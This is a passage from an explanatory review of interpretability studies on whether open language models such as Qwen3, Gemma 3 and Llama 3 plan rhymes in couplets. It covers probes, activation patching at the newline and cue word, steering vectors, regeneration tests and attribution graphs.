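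## Probing and patching the line break: is the rhyme stored there, and is it used?

Before anyone probed couplets, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to recover upcoming text from a single vector inside the open model GPT-J-6B. Their best method moved the vector into an unrelated prompt, trained to bring out the vector's contents. It recovered tokens up to three places beyond the next one, with an accuracy of about 48% at best. They did not call this planning, but Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the term for their own results in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. Dong and colleagues' probes read the activity at the end of a prompt and predicted the length of the coming answer, the number of steps in a solution or the animal in a story, all better than chance. Part of that success may come from the prompt itself, since a probe could predict many steps by detecting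 that a maths problem is hard, even if the model had no plan. They left open whether the models use the information. When Hanna and Ameisen patched the animal prompts, the animal rarely changed, which suggests that the activity at the last token has little influence in that task.

Ma and Rui ran probing and patching tests on couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In several of the models, probes can read the rhyme at the newline, but patching the newline has almost no effect.

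### Reading the rhyme from the newline

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the couplets for the probes from prompts that asked for varied subjects and rhymes. Ma and Rui removed the second line of each couplet and had the model under study write its own, always taking the most probable token. The probes had to predict the last word of the model's line, whether or not it rhymed.

Ma and Rui trained a separate probe, $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, for each layer and position. $W$ has a row of weights for each token in the model's vocabulary. Multiplying $W$ by the vector $h$ and adding $b$ gives each token a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For Gemma 3 27B, with 5,376 numbers in each vector and 262,208 tokens in the vocabulary, $W$ has about 1.4 billion weights. A probe that large could memorise its 1,000 training couplets, so only the results on the 200 test couplets are informative.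 They checked whether the target was among the probe's five best guesses, and separately whether the guess had the right rhyme according to the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary.

As a control, they had the models continue 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and trained similar probes to predict the token $k$ places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ grew, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. The rhyming word in the couplets also came eight tokens after the newline on average, but the newline probes predicted it far more accurately.

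This comparison rules out a general ability to see eight tokens ahead, but it does not show that the model has chosen a word. Ordinary sentences give few clues about the word eight tokens ahead, whereas the first line of a couplet limits the last word of the second to one rhyme family. A reader who sees "fright" can guess "night" or "light". A probe could do the same if the newline vector recorded only the sound of the cue word, because 1,000 training couplets are enough to learn which words usually complete a common rhyme. First lines from unrhymed verse would have been a closer control.

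Comparing positions within the couplets is more informative. In ordinary text, a probe does better the closer it is to its target, but in the couplets, probes at the cue word and the newline did better than probes at words in the second line, which are nearer the rhyme. At the cue word, accuracy was highest in early layers and declined later, as expected if the early layers mainly record which word it is. Accuracy at the newline followed a different curve from accuracy in the second line, which suggests that the models do something at the end of a line that they do not do at every token.

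To compare models, Ma and Rui subtracted the accuracy at the first word of the second line from the accuracy at the newline and took the largest difference in any layer. In Gemma 3 this gap was positive at every size and grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models up to 8B, the confidence intervals included zero, but the largest model in each of those two families had a clear gap.

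Taking the largest difference in any layer inflates the gap somewhat, because one of several dozen layers is likely to show a large difference by chance. That could account for part of the 0.11 in the smallest Gemma, but hardly for 0.38. The gap may also grow with model size because larger models rhyme better. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's examples, Qwen3 0.6B followed a line ending in "root" with a line ending in "sing". Even a perfect record of the sound of "root" at the newline would not help a probe predict "sing". A small gap in a small model can therefore mean either that the newline contains little about the rhyme or that the model doesn't use the rhyme when it picks the last word.

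### How a rhyme could sit at the newline unused

Ma and Rui point out that a successful newline probe may only have detected what they call passive attention accumulation. Attention heads at the newline attend to the first line. If one of them gives most of its weight to the cue word, it adds information about that word to the newline's residual stream, where a probe can read it. The probe's success doesn't show whether later positions ever retrieve that information.

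A model may carry information about the cue word to the newline even if it never uses it there to choose the rhyme at the end of the second line. At the newline it has to predict the first word of the second line, and the cue word's meaning can help. The circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues described is another possible reason, since a head that copies the previous word where that is useful will also do so at line breaks.

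The probe results also depend on the data. The CMU dictionary does not list every valid rhyme, so it may understate accuracy more for some rhyme families than for others. Claude's couplets may favour certain word pairs, and a probe could then learn those pairs instead of the rhyme. Intervening on the model avoids the second problem because it needs no training set.

### Swapping "fright" for "fear"

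For the fright and fear pair, Ma and Rui copy the newline vector from one layer of the "fear" run into the same place in the "fright" run. The word "fright" stays in the prompt, so without the patch the line would tend to end in a word such as "night". The model then writes the rest of the line 20 times, with some randomness, and they count how many endings rhyme with "fear". They repeat this for every layer, at both the newline and the cue word. One successful patch at the cue word produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

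All five pairs of prompts supply the first three words of the second line. These words come after the newline, so they do not affect its vector. Because they are fixed, a patch cannot change the rhyme by changing how the line begins, which removes one source of confusion. But the experiment also cannot detect whether a model chooses its opening words to suit a planned rhyme.

The other pairs of cue words are doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night and grief/pain. The words in each pair are close in meaning, so the patch changes the required rhyme but keeps the subject of the line much the same. A change of subject is therefore unlikely to explain a new ending.

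### The newline and the cue word in 14 models

Ma and Rui also replaced the vectors at one position in all layers at once. The table shows the percentage of 100 completions, 20 for each pair, that took the inserted rhyme, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Cue word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 (0–5) | 7 (3–14) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (9–23) | 2 (1–7) |
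| Qwen3 4B | 42 (33–52) | 7 (3–14) |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 (43–62) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 (53–72) | 7 (3–14) |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 (67–83) | 1 (0–5) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 (28–47) | 1 (0–5) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 (69–85) | 0 (0–4) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (83–94) | 0 (0–4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 (77–91) | 67 (57–75) |
| Llama 3 1B | 59 (49–68) | 2 (1–7) |
| Llama 3 3B | 87 (79–92) | 0 (0–4) |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 (70–86) | 0 (0–4) |
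| Llama 3 70B | 75 (66–82) | 2 (1–7) |

Replacing the cue word's vectors in all layers is almost the same as typing the other word, because the two prompts are identical before the cue word and the model computes everything after it from the replaced vectors. The cue-word column therefore mainly shows how often each model rhymes on these prompts, which is roughly the highest rate to expect from a patch at the newline. That rate is 1% for Qwen3 0.6B and 15% for Qwen3 1.7B. These two models rhyme too rarely for patching to show much about where a rhyme is stored.

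The newline patch is a harder test because the original cue word remains in place, and later positions can still attend to it. Gemma 3 27B nevertheless used the inserted rhyme in 67% of completions, about four-fifths of its 85% ceiling. No other model got above 7%.

Many of the small newline rates are probably accidental. Qwen3 0.6B reached 7% at the newline but only 1% at the cue word, and a model that doesn't follow a new cue word is unlikely to be following a plan derived from it. Ma and Rui's caption describes Gemma 3 27B as the only model whose newline interval excludes zero, although the intervals for several Qwen3 models exclude it too. All these intervals are too narrow because they assume the 100 completions are independent, when the completions come from only five pairs of prompts. In the layer-by-layer experiments, where the intervals account for the shared prompts, the upper limits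 at the newline are as high as 21% for Qwen3 but no higher than 9% for Llama 3. The data therefore don't rule out a weak newline effect in the Qwen3 models.

Gemma 3 12B is the clearest example of a model whose rhyme can be read from the newline but has no measured effect there. The model follows the cue word 90% of the time, and its newline probe beats the probe on the next word, yet patching the newline changed none of 100 endings. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B show much the same pattern.

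A failed newline patch does not quite prove that the newline plays no part. In an ordinary run, the newline and the cue word carry the same rhyme, but the patch makes them differ. The model might use both and give more weight to the cue word. Patches at the cue word partly address this, because in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B they stayed effective across the layers, including layers where the newline already contained the original rhyme. The ending therefore followed the cue word whether Ma and Rui patched the newline or the cue word itself. In these models, the newline could at most hold a backup that rarely determines the rhyme.

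The team also patched the words that open the second line. Replacing "and", "hoped" or "that" with its counterpart from the other run never switched the rhyme in any model, even in all layers at once, so none of these words carries the rhyme forward on its own. After three words of the second line, the models still depend on the end of the first line, but they differ in whether they depend on the cue word or the newline.

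### The handoff in Gemma 3 27B

Patching one layer at a time shows roughly at which layer the newline becomes important. In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, patching the cue word usually switches the rhyme and patching the newline does not. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the cue word drops sharply while the effect at the newline rises. The newline effect peaks at 63% in layer 33, with a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui call this crossover a handoff.

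This pattern would appear if attention heads copied information from the cue word to the newline around layer 30. Before that layer, changing the cue word to "fear" would make the heads copy "fear", while patching only the newline would have little effect because the heads would still add "fright" to it. After that layer, patching the cue word would be too late to change what was copied, but patching the newline would replace the information that later positions read.

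The falling effect of patching the cue word matters as much as the rising effect of patching the newline. A newline patch can show that the model is able to take its rhyme from there, but the model may do so only because the patch introduced a conflicting rhyme. A late patch at the cue word leaves the newline untouched and no longer changes the rhyme, which suggests that the model normally has what it needs from the cue word by about layer 30.

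The newline can determine the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, but it isn't necessarily the only route from the cue word to the rhyme. Heads at later positions might also read the cue word before layer 30, while it still affects the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that the model could still rhyme when they blocked all later positions from attending to the newline but left the cue word visible. Either the model normally uses both positions, or it can fall back on the cue word when the newline is blocked.

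Tokenization alone does not explain why Gemma 3 27B was the only model Ma and Rui tested that showed an effect at the newline. Gemma 3 is the only one of the three families that keeps the comma as a separate token, but the smaller Gemma 3 models split the text in the same way and show no newline effect. Patching the comma in Gemma 3 27B also had almost no effect, although the comma is closer to the cue word. The newline effect depends on something the 27B model learned and the 12B model did not. Size alone cannot explain it, given the results for Llama 3.1 70B. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced newline effect in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

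### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the newline. Replacing the output of any single head in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by their attention weight from the newline to the cue word. Three heads attended to almost nothing else, with weights of about 0.99 for one in layer 30 and 0.97 and 0.95 for two in layer 28. Another group in layers 28 to 36 had weights between 0.35 and 0.55.

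Next they took the highest-ranked heads as a group and replaced their outputs with those from the run with the other cue word. Replacing the top one, two or three heads changed almost no rhymes, but replacing the top five switched 46% of them. Replacing the entire newline vector at the best layer switched 63%, so the five heads reproduced about three-quarters of the full effect. When three or fewer heads are replaced, the remaining heads may still supply enough of the original rhyme to outweigh the change.

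A head's output at the newline can differ between the two runs because of what it reads from the cue word, or because earlier layers have changed the newline's own vector. To isolate what the heads read from the cue word, Ma and Rui used a two-stage method called path patching. They first ran the "fright" prompt with only the cue word's vector replaced by the one for "fear", and recorded each head's output at the newline. They then ran the original "fright" prompt and inserted the recorded outputs for the chosen heads, leaving the cue word's vector unchanged.

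With the same five heads, this switched 57% of the rhymes, or about 90% of the full effect. Randomly chosen heads switched none, and a control set based on the comma also switched none. The 90% is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval that extends beyond 100%. A more selective intervention would normally have a smaller effect than the simpler one, but here it had a larger one, which suggests that the results vary a lot with so few prompts. Adding more heads lowered the rate to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen.

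Replacing the outputs of feed-forward layers at the newline switched no rhymes. These layers could not have carried the rhyme from the cue word, but they could have used it at the newline to choose the next line's final word. If that choice decided the ending, we might expect replacing their outputs to change at least some rhymes.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues found their "rabbit" and "habit" features in a stand-in for Claude's feed-forward layers, and changing those features at the newline changed the ending. In Gemma 3 27B, the decisive part of the newline vector seems to be what attention copied from the cue word, which is more likely to be that word's identity or sound than a rhyming word the model has already chosen. The comparison is inexact because Lindsey and colleagues pushed features well beyond their normal strength, while Ma and Rui inserted natural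 activity and left in place the attention heads that supply the original rhyme. Still, Ma and Rui's scoring accepts any word that rhymes with the inserted cue, so their patching results do not require the model to have planned a specific word.

### What five pairs of prompts can establish

All the patching results come from the same five pairs of cue words. At layer 33 of Gemma 3 27B, the newline patch switched 40% of rhymes for the least responsive pair and 90% for the most responsive. When they calculate intervals for individual layers, Ma and Rui reasonably treat the pair, not the completion, as the unit, and resample the five pairs thousands of times to see how much the average moves. With so few pairs, these intervals are approximate. They are good enough to separate 63% from zero, but not to show that one set of heads works slightly better than another.

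General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the switches. A damaged vector might stop a line from rhyming, but it is unlikely to make the line rhyme with "fear". The controls at the cue word support this. For the "fright" and "fear" pair, real patches there switched up to 96% of rhymes in Gemma 3 27B and 90% in Qwen3 32B. Patching in a vector of zeros or one from an unrelated sentence switched at most 17% in any layer.

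They also repeated the comparison with steering, which covers many more prompts. Like Maar and colleagues, they made steering vectors from the average differences between rhyme families, using ten families with 100 first lines each, and tested each vector on 20 new prompts. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the cue word lost its effect near layer 30, while steering at the newline produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions between layers 30 and 40. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, steering worked at the cue word but not at the newline. The steering was 1.5 times as strong as the natural difference, so the higher percentages in Gemma do not mean that the newline matters more than the patches suggested. The agreement between steering and patching on location is more important, because it makes it unlikely that the difference between the three models is an accident of five word pairs.

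There is therefore good evidence that the newline has an effect in Gemma 3 27B and that it has little influence in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. However, Ma and Rui tested only couplets, not longer poems, prose or code, so a model that rereads the cue word in a couplet might still store something at a boundary in another task.

Their experiments also do not test backward planning. One patch that inserted "dread" in place of "doom" led to the line "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed". A bed can creak, but so can a door or a stair, so the model could have written "creaking" before choosing an ending. The scoring checks only whether "bed" rhymes with "dread". Having the model fill in the last word again without the first line, as Maar and colleagues do, could show whether "heard a creaking" favours an "-ed" ending.

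## Steering the rhyme with average activity differences

Maar and colleagues ran this fill-in test, which they call regeneration, on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They combined it with steering at the end of the first line to see whether this changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They found both effects across the models and concluded that planning appears in smaller models than earlier work had suggested.

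The method is cheap because it needs no transcoder. On Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, the team estimated computing costs of $600 to $800. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's four authors, commented there that the project would not be groundbreaking but that it was worth checking whether very simple techniques could reproduce a result first found with complicated ones.

### Building the vectors

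The main experiment uses ten rhyme families: -ing, -air, -ip, -oat, -ird, -ee, -ight, -ake, -ow and -it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The team randomly chose 20 lines from each family for testing and used the other 85 to build the vectors. They checked the lines used for the vectors by hand and replaced any with the wrong rhyme.

In some families, a large share of the lines ended in the same word. If half of the -ight lines ended in "night", their average would reflect that word, including its association with darkness, more than the rhyme sound. The team replaced the training lines for some of these families with a balanced set of five lines for each of 17 words, and found that balanced data produced better vectors.

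The steering vector is the average activity over the target family's 85 training lines minus the average over the original family's 85. Averaging removes much of what is particular to each line, so the difference mostly reflects what separates the two families. The team multiplies the vector by 1.5 and adds it in one layer at one token, either the cue word or the newline. They searched across layers for the one where steering worked best, so the main results reflect each model's most steerable layer.

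They steered each family towards the next two in the list above, returning to the start after -it. For example, they steered lines ending in -ight towards -ake and -ow. This gives 20 pairs of families. With 20 test lines for each pair, there are 400 steered prompts per model.

The team also varied the number of training lines for the Gemma 3 models. Extra lines mostly helped the less capable models, while the most capable ones responded well to a vector built from a few lines or even a single pair. A vector from a single pair is close to what Ma and Rui insert when they patch, which helps explain why steering and patching agree about Gemma 3 27B.

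### From "wing" to "light"

Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steer it from -ing to -ight at the newline, in layer 27, the second line still begins "Soaring above" but continues "bathed in golden light". This example comes from a handful of couplets that the team studied more closely, and its pair of rhyme families is not one of the 20 in the main experiment.

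They measured the change where the two versions first differ, using logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Without steering, the logit for "bathed" is 14.5 below the logit for "where", so "where" is about two million times as likely as "bathed". With steering, the logit for "bathed" is 3.39 above the logit for "where", so "bathed" is about 30 times as likely as "where".

The lines first differ three words before the rhyme, at a word that rhymes with neither "wing" nor "light". If the rhyme affected only the model's choice of the last word, we would expect "where" to stay unchanged.

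The vector might instead have changed what the line is about. Lines that end in -ight are often about light or darkness, and a push towards that subject might produce "bathed in golden light". This explanation works less well for another couplet, which begins "He stubbed his toe, a striking pain". The model's second line starts "Now he's laid upon the floor," and ends "in vain" without steering, but "quite sick" when steered from -ain to -ick. Words such as "brick", "trick" and "sick" have no subject in common, and "sick" suits the injured man in this poem.

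### Removing the first line

The regeneration test checks for this kind of preparation across all the couplets. The researchers remove the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model complete the second line without steering. They compare how often it produces the intended rhyme with the rate expected by chance.

Of the two lines about the bird, "Soaring above bathed in golden" leads strongly to "light", even for a reader who has never seen the first line, while "Soaring above where true joy will" could end in "sing", "be" or "reign". The steered line would therefore probably pass the test, but the unsteered line might not. The comparison with chance is necessary because "light" and "night" are common endings in English verse, so some lines would end that way whatever the model had prepared.

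Maar and colleagues found that models filled in a word from the target family on steered lines about as often as they filled in a word from the original family on unsteered lines. In Gemma 3 27B, the two rates were also close when the team compared them family by family, so the result does not depend on -ight alone. If steering had changed only the last word, the middle of the line would still have suited the original rhyme, and the models would have tended to fill in a word from the original family.

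In some steered lines, the earlier words do not prepare for the rhyme. In one side experiment, Gemma 2 9B wrote several second lines for a couplet about a house of "reddish brick". An unsteered sample read "And stood for years, a testament to stick." A sample steered towards -ore read "And stood for years, a testament to yore." The two lines differ only in their last word, and almost any noun can follow "a testament to".

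The test also doesn't measure how far ahead the preparation starts. In the bird couplet, the word "golden" might be enough to bring back "light". A model that prepared the rhyme only one word ahead could therefore score well. Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter version of the test and found no strong preparation in Qwen3.

### How early the line changes

Four further measures compare the model's predictions with and without steering at every token of the second line. In both runs the model processes the same finished couplet, so an early change of word cannot affect the later comparisons by altering the text. The first measure is the share of tokens at which the model's most likely next token differs. The second is the share at which the whole distribution of predictions changes substantially, meaning that the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds 1:

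$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ without steering, and $q(v)$ is its probability with steering. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The other two measures show how far from the end of the line each kind of change first appears.

In one example, Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from -ee rhymes to -ight rhymes. After "Now", the first word of the second line, steering changed the most likely next token from "it" to "all", though the steered and unsteered distributions were still similar. At a comma later in the line, the distributions differed by more than the threshold. Steering can therefore affect a line from its first words, which the regeneration test could not show.

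However, these measures do not show whether the new predictions lead towards the new rhyme. Among couplets that rhymed reliably, an earlier effect was not associated with better rhyming. In some lines, a suitable rhyming word appeared before the line would naturally have ended.

### Differences between models

In most models, steering at the cue word produced the target rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed with its own cue word. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were the worst at rhyming without steering.

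Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones on regeneration and on the probability measures, and instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models. Size made much less difference to how early in the line the predictions first changed. The tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models, and slightly better than the tuned Qwen3 8B despite having one-eighth as many parameters.

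Maar and colleagues suggest that the training that turns a base model into an assistant may strengthen planning. But all their measures correlate with the ability to rhyme. A model that often fails to rhyme will also often fail to prepare for a rhyme, so part of the apparent improvement in planning may just reflect better rhyming.

Jacopin repeated the steering on three small models and raised another objection to comparing model families, because multiplying the average difference between two rhyme families by 1.5 gives pushes of very different sizes. That difference had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering cut the share of rhyming lines from 60% to 30%, while in Gemma 2 2B a multiplier of 1 raised it by 20 percentage points. This contrast remained when the pushes were matched in size.

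This is a good reason not to rank model families by how well they respond to steering, but it is less damaging to the main result. Models' ordinary activity vectors differ in length, so a push of 116 may be relatively modest in one model and a push of 11 relatively strong in another. Maar and colleagues also mostly compare each steered model with the same model unsteered. Unlike the original, Jacopin's repetition always steered at about 80% of the model's depth, whereas steering at the cue word usually works best in lower layers. A fall in rhyming also doesn't show that the line took on the target rhyme.

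An earlier paper by Jacopin failed to steer rhymes with contrastive steering vectors, which also come from differences in activity. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, they reached less than 0.5% for each of 20 rhyme groups. The same method worked for facts, changing "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%. The paper at first concluded that rhyme planning was invisible without transcoder features. A revised version limits this claim to the methods it tested, in view of the results from Maar and colleagues. Small base models were also the hardest to steer in their study, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

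### A new plan or a new cue word

Steering at the cue word has the same weakness as patching it in an early layer, because it may only change which word the model has to rhyme with. The vector is roughly the difference between an average -ight word and an average -ing word, so adding it to "wing" may give the model something close to its usual activity for a word like "light". Even a model that improvises would then end the line in an -ight word. Steering at the cue word typically works in the lower layers, which fits this explanation.

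Maar and colleagues did rule out a narrow version of the objection, that the vector only swaps one final token for another. This could happen if all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token, such as "ight". But about 70% of the rhyming words are single tokens in the Gemma models, and about half are in Llama 3 and Qwen3. Words that the models split often have different last tokens, as with "fla-ir" and "g-lare" in Gemma 2. The results also hardly changed when the team kept only the test lines whose cue word was a single token in every model. However, the vector could still change the sound that the model has to match.

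The regeneration results are a stronger reply to this objection. If steering only changed the cue word, a model that improvises would still write the middle of its line without regard to the rhyme. With the first line removed, those middle words would then lead to the target rhyme family no more often than chance. Instead, they lead to it about as often as unsteered lines lead to their own rhyme families. The rhyme therefore affects words before the last one, whatever cue word the model is responding to.

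The vector may still encode some subject matter as well as sound. The balanced training lines reduce this problem, which should matter least for rhyme families such as -ip and -it, whose words have little related meaning.

But a model could prepare for a rhyme without storing a plan separately from the cue word. It could look back at the cue word each time it chooses a word and favour phrases that can end in the right sound. Maar and colleagues would count this as planning, and it is more than improvisation, but it is much less than Lindsey and colleagues reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for two particular words were active at the newline. For most of the 23 models, the reply therefore shows that the rhyme influences the line early, but not whether anything other than the cue word stores the rhyme.

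### Steering at the newline

Steering at the newline is a better test of the objection because it leaves the model's activity at "wing" unchanged. If the next line still ends in "light", steering at the newline has affected the rhyme more than the cue word has.

Steering at the newline worked in the middle layers of some models, but the effect was strong only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, both base and tuned. Newline steering produced the target rhyme slightly less often than steering at the cue word, but the measures of planning were about the same. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information about the original rhyme still reaches the second line directly from the cue word and weakens the effect. Ma and Rui later found the same newline effect in Gemma 3 27B with their own prompts and vectors.

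To find out how the steering reaches the second line, the researchers looked for attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that read from the direction of the steering vector. Two stood out, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. The researchers recorded the outputs of both heads in a steered run, at the token where the steered and unsteered lines diverge, and inserted them into an unsteered run at the same token. The table shows the logit of the first steered word minus that of the first unsteered word, so a positive number means the model favours the steered version.

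| Cue word | Last word without steering | Last word with steering | Logit difference, unsteered | Logit difference, two heads patched | Logit difference, steered | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | trick | rain | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| pain | vain | sick | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| wing | sing | light | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| height | night | sing | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

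The percentage is the change from patching divided by the change from steering. In the bird couplet, for example, patching moves the difference by 16.56 and steering by 17.89. Patching just two heads therefore reproduces most of the effect of steering, though in the last couplet it does not make the model prefer the steered ending.

Both heads attend only to the cue word and the newline at every token of the second line, but they significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. Feed-forward layers 30 to 39 then convert what the heads copy into predictions of particular words. Patching these layers instead recovered nearly all of the steering effect.

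This is a plausible mechanism for preparing a rhyme without choosing the rhyming word in advance. The rhyme sound stays available at the end of the first line, the heads bring it forward, and the later layers use it to choose "bathed" over "where". But the evidence comes from four couplets, which the researchers chose because steering had a strong effect near the middle of the line. They do not know whether other models rely on so few heads.

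### Evidence without a steering vector

The team also blocked Gemma 3 27B from attending to the cue word, the newline or both, then measured rhyming and regeneration. They did this because steering cannot show what a model does when nobody intervenes on its activity at the newline. The model still planned well with either one blocked, but it could no longer do the task well with both blocked. Regeneration was highest with neither blocked.

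The condition with the cue word blocked is the most informative. The model could still prepare for the right rhyme without an added vector or a changed prompt. Since the model failed when the newline was blocked as well, the newline must hold enough information about the rhyme to replace the cue word. The changed-cue objection does not apply, because the cue word stayed the same.

GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, provides similar evidence for Gemma 2 9B. One feature in layer 20 activates on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with -ight rhymes, it was also systematically active at the newline after the first line, but not at the newline after the second, when no further rhyme was needed. Maar and colleagues found a feature for the same sound in Llama 3.1 8B, but its activity at the newline was no higher than on words from a different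 rhyme family. This is consistent with newline steering failing in that model.

They also steered Gemma 2 9B with features instead of average differences. After "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep", they pushed the model's activity at the newline from an "-eep" feature towards the "-ight" feature. Of 1,000 second lines, 832 ended in the target rhyme. The endings included "with all their might" as well as "darkest night" and "bright light", so the steering seems to have changed the sound more than the subject. This result comes from a single prompt, and the steering strength needed separate tuning.

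Together, these results partly answer the objection for two models by showing that a position other than the cue word can determine the rhyme. They do not show that the model has chosen an ending and stored it at that position. The newline may contain only a copy of the cue word's sound, as the five heads that Ma and Rui found in Gemma 3 27B suggest. In that case, the model is still responding to a changed cue, stored at a later token.

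### Steering towards a particular word

The changed-cue objection can't explain a successful switch between two words that rhyme with each other, because both fit the cue word equally well. Maar and colleagues tried this with "night" and "light". The planning document on Manifund proposed running every experiment on specific words as well as rhyme families, but the paper documents only the "night" and "light" test, in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

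Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 20 couplets ending in each word, with first lines that strongly suggested that word. The researchers generated 500 second lines for each first line and kept a first line only if at least 80% of its second lines ended in the expected word, which left a handful for each word. They used these to build steering vectors at the newline and tested the vectors on one new first line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", again with 500 samples.

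Switching between the two words worked less well than switching between rhyme families, especially in Gemma 2 9B. The team reports similar results from other attempts and suggests that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models, perhaps including Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Vectors built from so few lines are likely to be noisy, so the small effect in Gemma 2 9B doesn't rule out a planned word. The larger effect in Gemma 3 27B is also hard to interpret, because a first line that strongly suggests "night" will tend to be about darkness, and one that suggests "light" about brightness. The vector could have changed the poem's subject and so made the matching word more likely without replacing any planned word. Testing a pair of rhyming words with less contrast in meaning, on many first lines, would better show whether either model chooses its last word in advance.

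## Attribution graphs of couplets in Qwen-3

A steering vector made from average differences can change a rhyme, but it is hard to tell whether the vector represents a sound, a word or a topic. Attribution graphs split a model's activity into features that researchers can inspect one at a time. Hanna and Ameisen used them to trace how five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, write couplets. Their study is the closest counterpart on open models to the Claude experiments. They found that the models mostly look up the rhyme late in the second line and do little to prepare for it.

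The Qwen3 and Claude studies share methods, and Ameisen worked on both. Hanna did the Qwen3 work in Anthropic's Fellows program. However, a wish to confirm the Claude result is unlikely to explain the Qwen3 finding, which mostly goes against it.

### From one prompt to a graph

Hanna and Ameisen made their graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it with Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. The library needs a language model and a transcoder for each of the model's feed-forward layers. For a layer with input $h$ and output $h'$, the Qwen3 transcoders give

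$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} + e$$

Here $z$ has 163,840 entries per layer, the ReLU function sets negative feature strengths to zero, and $e$ is the error that remains.

These are per-layer transcoders, unlike the cross-layer one used for Claude. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025) found that cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, though the per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. Using per-layer transcoders could therefore hide parts of the mechanism in Qwen3, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference from Claude.

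To make a graph, the library runs the model on a single prompt and records the active features, the transcoders' errors and the attention patterns. It then replaces each feed-forward layer with its transcoder plus the recorded error. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The library also freezes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the vectors between layers, so that the contributions to each feature can be added together.

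To trace an output such as "laid", the library runs one backward pass through the substitute model, which gives the direct contribution of every earlier feature to that output. It repeats this for the most influential contributing features, up to a limit that Hanna and Ameisen set at 7,500. It then prunes the result, keeping enough features to account for 80% of the total influence and enough connections to account for 98%. The calculation takes seconds for Qwen3 0.6B and a minute or two for Qwen3 14B.

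Reading the graph is the slow part, because researchers label and group the features by hand. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that error nodes are often so common that researchers can't trace important paths. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so explaining how a model rhymes in general requires comparing many graphs.

### Rhyming by model size

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write first lines on 43 topics, such as coming of age and animals and wildlife, and kept 985 lines after filtering them by hand. They used new lines to make it less likely that a model would complete a couplet from memory. They then asked each model to write only the next line, with its reasoning mode switched off so that it could not work out a rhyme in writing first. At each step, the model output its most likely next token.

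The paper prints the replies to five of the first lines. The table shows the last word of each reply.

| First line ends in | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | sing | love | doubt | undo | fruit | undo |
| breath | kind | keep | reach | tread | death | death |
| trees | edge | sigh | breeze | breeze | decreases | leaves |
| spring | gone | green | song | sing | clung | sting |
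| light | lost | it | day | night | night | fight |

The two smallest models never rhyme, the 4B model rhymes once, and the three largest rhyme three times each. Some failures are near misses, such as "breath" and "tread", which share a vowel but not the final consonant.

Over the whole dataset, the larger models produced a full rhyme more than half the time, and about 60% of the time at 14B. When shared vowels are also counted, the rate was over 70% from 8B upwards and about 80% at 14B. These figures are consistent with the patching experiments by Ma and Rui, in which Qwen3 14B followed a new cue word in 63% of completions.

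Hanna and Ameisen made graphs only for couplets that rhymed, up to 100 per model. The graphs therefore show how a model finds a rhyme when it succeeds. They cannot show whether a model that failed to rhyme had no plan or had one and did not carry it out.

### From "stayed" to "laid"

One of the graphs explains how Qwen3 14B completed this couplet:

> Fury burns where calm once stayed,
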